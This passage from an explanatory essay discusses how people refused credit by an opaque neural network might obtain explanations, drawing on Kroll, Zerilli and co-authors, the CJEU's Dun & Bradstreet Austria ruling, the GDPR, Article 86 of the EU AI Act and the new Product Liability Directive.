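Marta can now see that paying off a small debt would be enough. This explains the decision even though nobody has interpreted the network, so Krishnan's argument works for much of what she needs. But the bank chooses which rows to show her, and there may be an easier change that nobody tried. Some rows might also be useless as advice. Kroll points out that a model could learn that people in good clothes tend to have higher incomes and so repay more often, although good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. A row showing that better clothes would change the decision would still be worth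 having, because it would expose a model that the bank should not be using.

A harder objection for Krishnan is that some people want to understand what happened to them for its own sake, and an audit or a list of useful changes cannot replace that understanding. But if Rebera and his co-authors are right, even a perfectly interpretable network might not provide it.

### Who decided to use it

People can still be responsible for Marta's score of 14 per cent when the bank and the company that made the network both say that they don't know why she got it. Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks that people who call such systems inscrutable are looking in the wrong place. Someone decided that this network was fit for deciding on loans, and must have had grounds for thinking so. We can ask who set its requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know that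 it does what they wanted. Kroll compares the case with online advertising. It may be hard to say why one person saw one advertisement, but the companies know enough about their systems to spend heavily on them, because they are profitable. He calls inscrutability a choice by those in control, and calls deploying an inadequate system malpractice.

Kroll opposes an individual right to explanation for similar reasons. Explaining one refusal doesn't show how the bank treats whole groups, and it leaves the bank as powerful as before. Wrong results can also come with plausible explanations, and people tend to believe a machine's output. He would rather organisations disclosed their assumptions, choices and tests.

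Kroll goes too far when he claims that one can always examine and explain a system's mechanism. Even a tiny network can have many incompatible interpretations, and he concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand mechanistically. A bank could document every decision it made about the network and still not know what raised Marta's score. Those documents would be more useful to a regulator than to Marta, who wants to know whether to pay off a debt. But the bank chose a network that nobody could explain, and it should answer for that choice if an interpretable model would have done nearly as well.

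### Whether a loan officer would do better

In 2019 John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan asked whether critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer who turned Marta down might also be wrong about what swayed him, and nobody would ask to inspect his brain. Zerilli and his co-authors worry that some proposed rules set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. They recommend explaining algorithms the way people justify their own actions, by referring to beliefs and aims, as in Dennett's intentional stance, rather than by describing a system's internal workings. On this view, it could be enough to tell Marta that the system aims to predict repayment and took her debts as a bad sign.

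But an officer's stated reason is useful even if it was not the real cause. If he tells Marta that her debts are too high, she can ask why he lent to a neighbour who owes more, and his manager can expect him to apply the same limit next week. Giving the reason commits him to it. A reason that a program attaches to a score commits nobody unless the bank checks that the network's other decisions are consistent with it. Marta could also try another officer, but if several banks buy the same network, they will all refuse her. These differences justify asking more of a bank when it uses a machine, though they do not show that it must fully explain the mechanism. They also do not excuse officers who give vague answers.

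### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began with a much smaller refusal than Marta's. A mobile phone company in Austria denied a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. It claimed that the remaining details were protected as trade secrets.

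The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated system makes a significant decision about them. A Vienna court asked what this means. Its appointed expert thought the customer should get, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor.

The judges in Luxembourg took a different approach, holding that the customer had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result, so that she could give her view and contest the decision. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. A company must provide the explanation even if its system is complex. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm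 to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The GDPR right covers Marta's case because the network alone led to the refusal. It would also apply if her bank had bought only a score from an outside firm and relied heavily on it. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the same court ruled in 2023 that such a score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The duty falls on whoever controls the use of her data, here the bank, and the maker's ignorance does not excuse it. The bank can offer her the table of altered entries. It must also let a person review the decision and hear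 her side, which may help her understand the decision more than the table does.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the explanation describe what was "actually applied". The bank could have a chatbot write Marta a short, clear and sensible letter about her debts, but the letter might have nothing to do with how the network produced her score. The table is safer, since anyone with the same version of the network can rerun the application and check it. However, the table only shows how the score responds to changes, and a strict judge might not accept that as the principles behind the score. A bank that could offer nothing better would then have to stop using the network for such decisions.

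### Article 86 and its dates

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

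Article 86 applies even if a person makes the final decision, so it would help Marta if a loan officer had considered her score along with other evidence. In her actual case it adds little, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Its wording also does not make clear how much the bank must tell her. The statement "Your score was 14 per cent and our limit is 10" describes the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but it would not tell her what to change.

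Article 86's starting date is also unclear. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the July 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86. They did postpone the sections on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. Marta's lawyer could argue that Article 86 needs only the list, which already exists, while the bank's lawyer could argue that no system on the list is high-risk until the classification rule applies. Applicants would therefore have a stronger case from December 2027. Even then, the regulation keeps a grace period for systems already on the market whose design does not change significantly, so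 a bank with an older network may argue that it owes no explanation under the Act.

### When nobody can prove the defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Normally the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which an opaque network could make impossible. Courts must therefore presume the defect, the causal link or both if the person faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

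Suppose a hospital buys a new program in 2027 that repeats the old pneumonia network's mistake. The program rates a man with asthma as low-risk, the hospital sends him home, and he suffers lasting lung damage. He cannot show which weights are responsible, but an expert could rerun his record without the asthma and find that the predicted risk rises, the opposite of what doctors would expect. A court could conclude that a defect is likely and presume it. The manufacturer would then have to prove otherwise, and it could not do that by saying it doesn't know how the program reached its estimate. It could still defend itself by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but a simple test would have revealed this one.

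The directive does not cover Marta's refused loan, because her loss is purely financial. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. Distress at a refusal she cannot understand counts only if it becomes a diagnosable illness. Even then, she would have to convince a court that the network was unsafe, which is difficult when it only made an accurate estimate of how often people like her repay.
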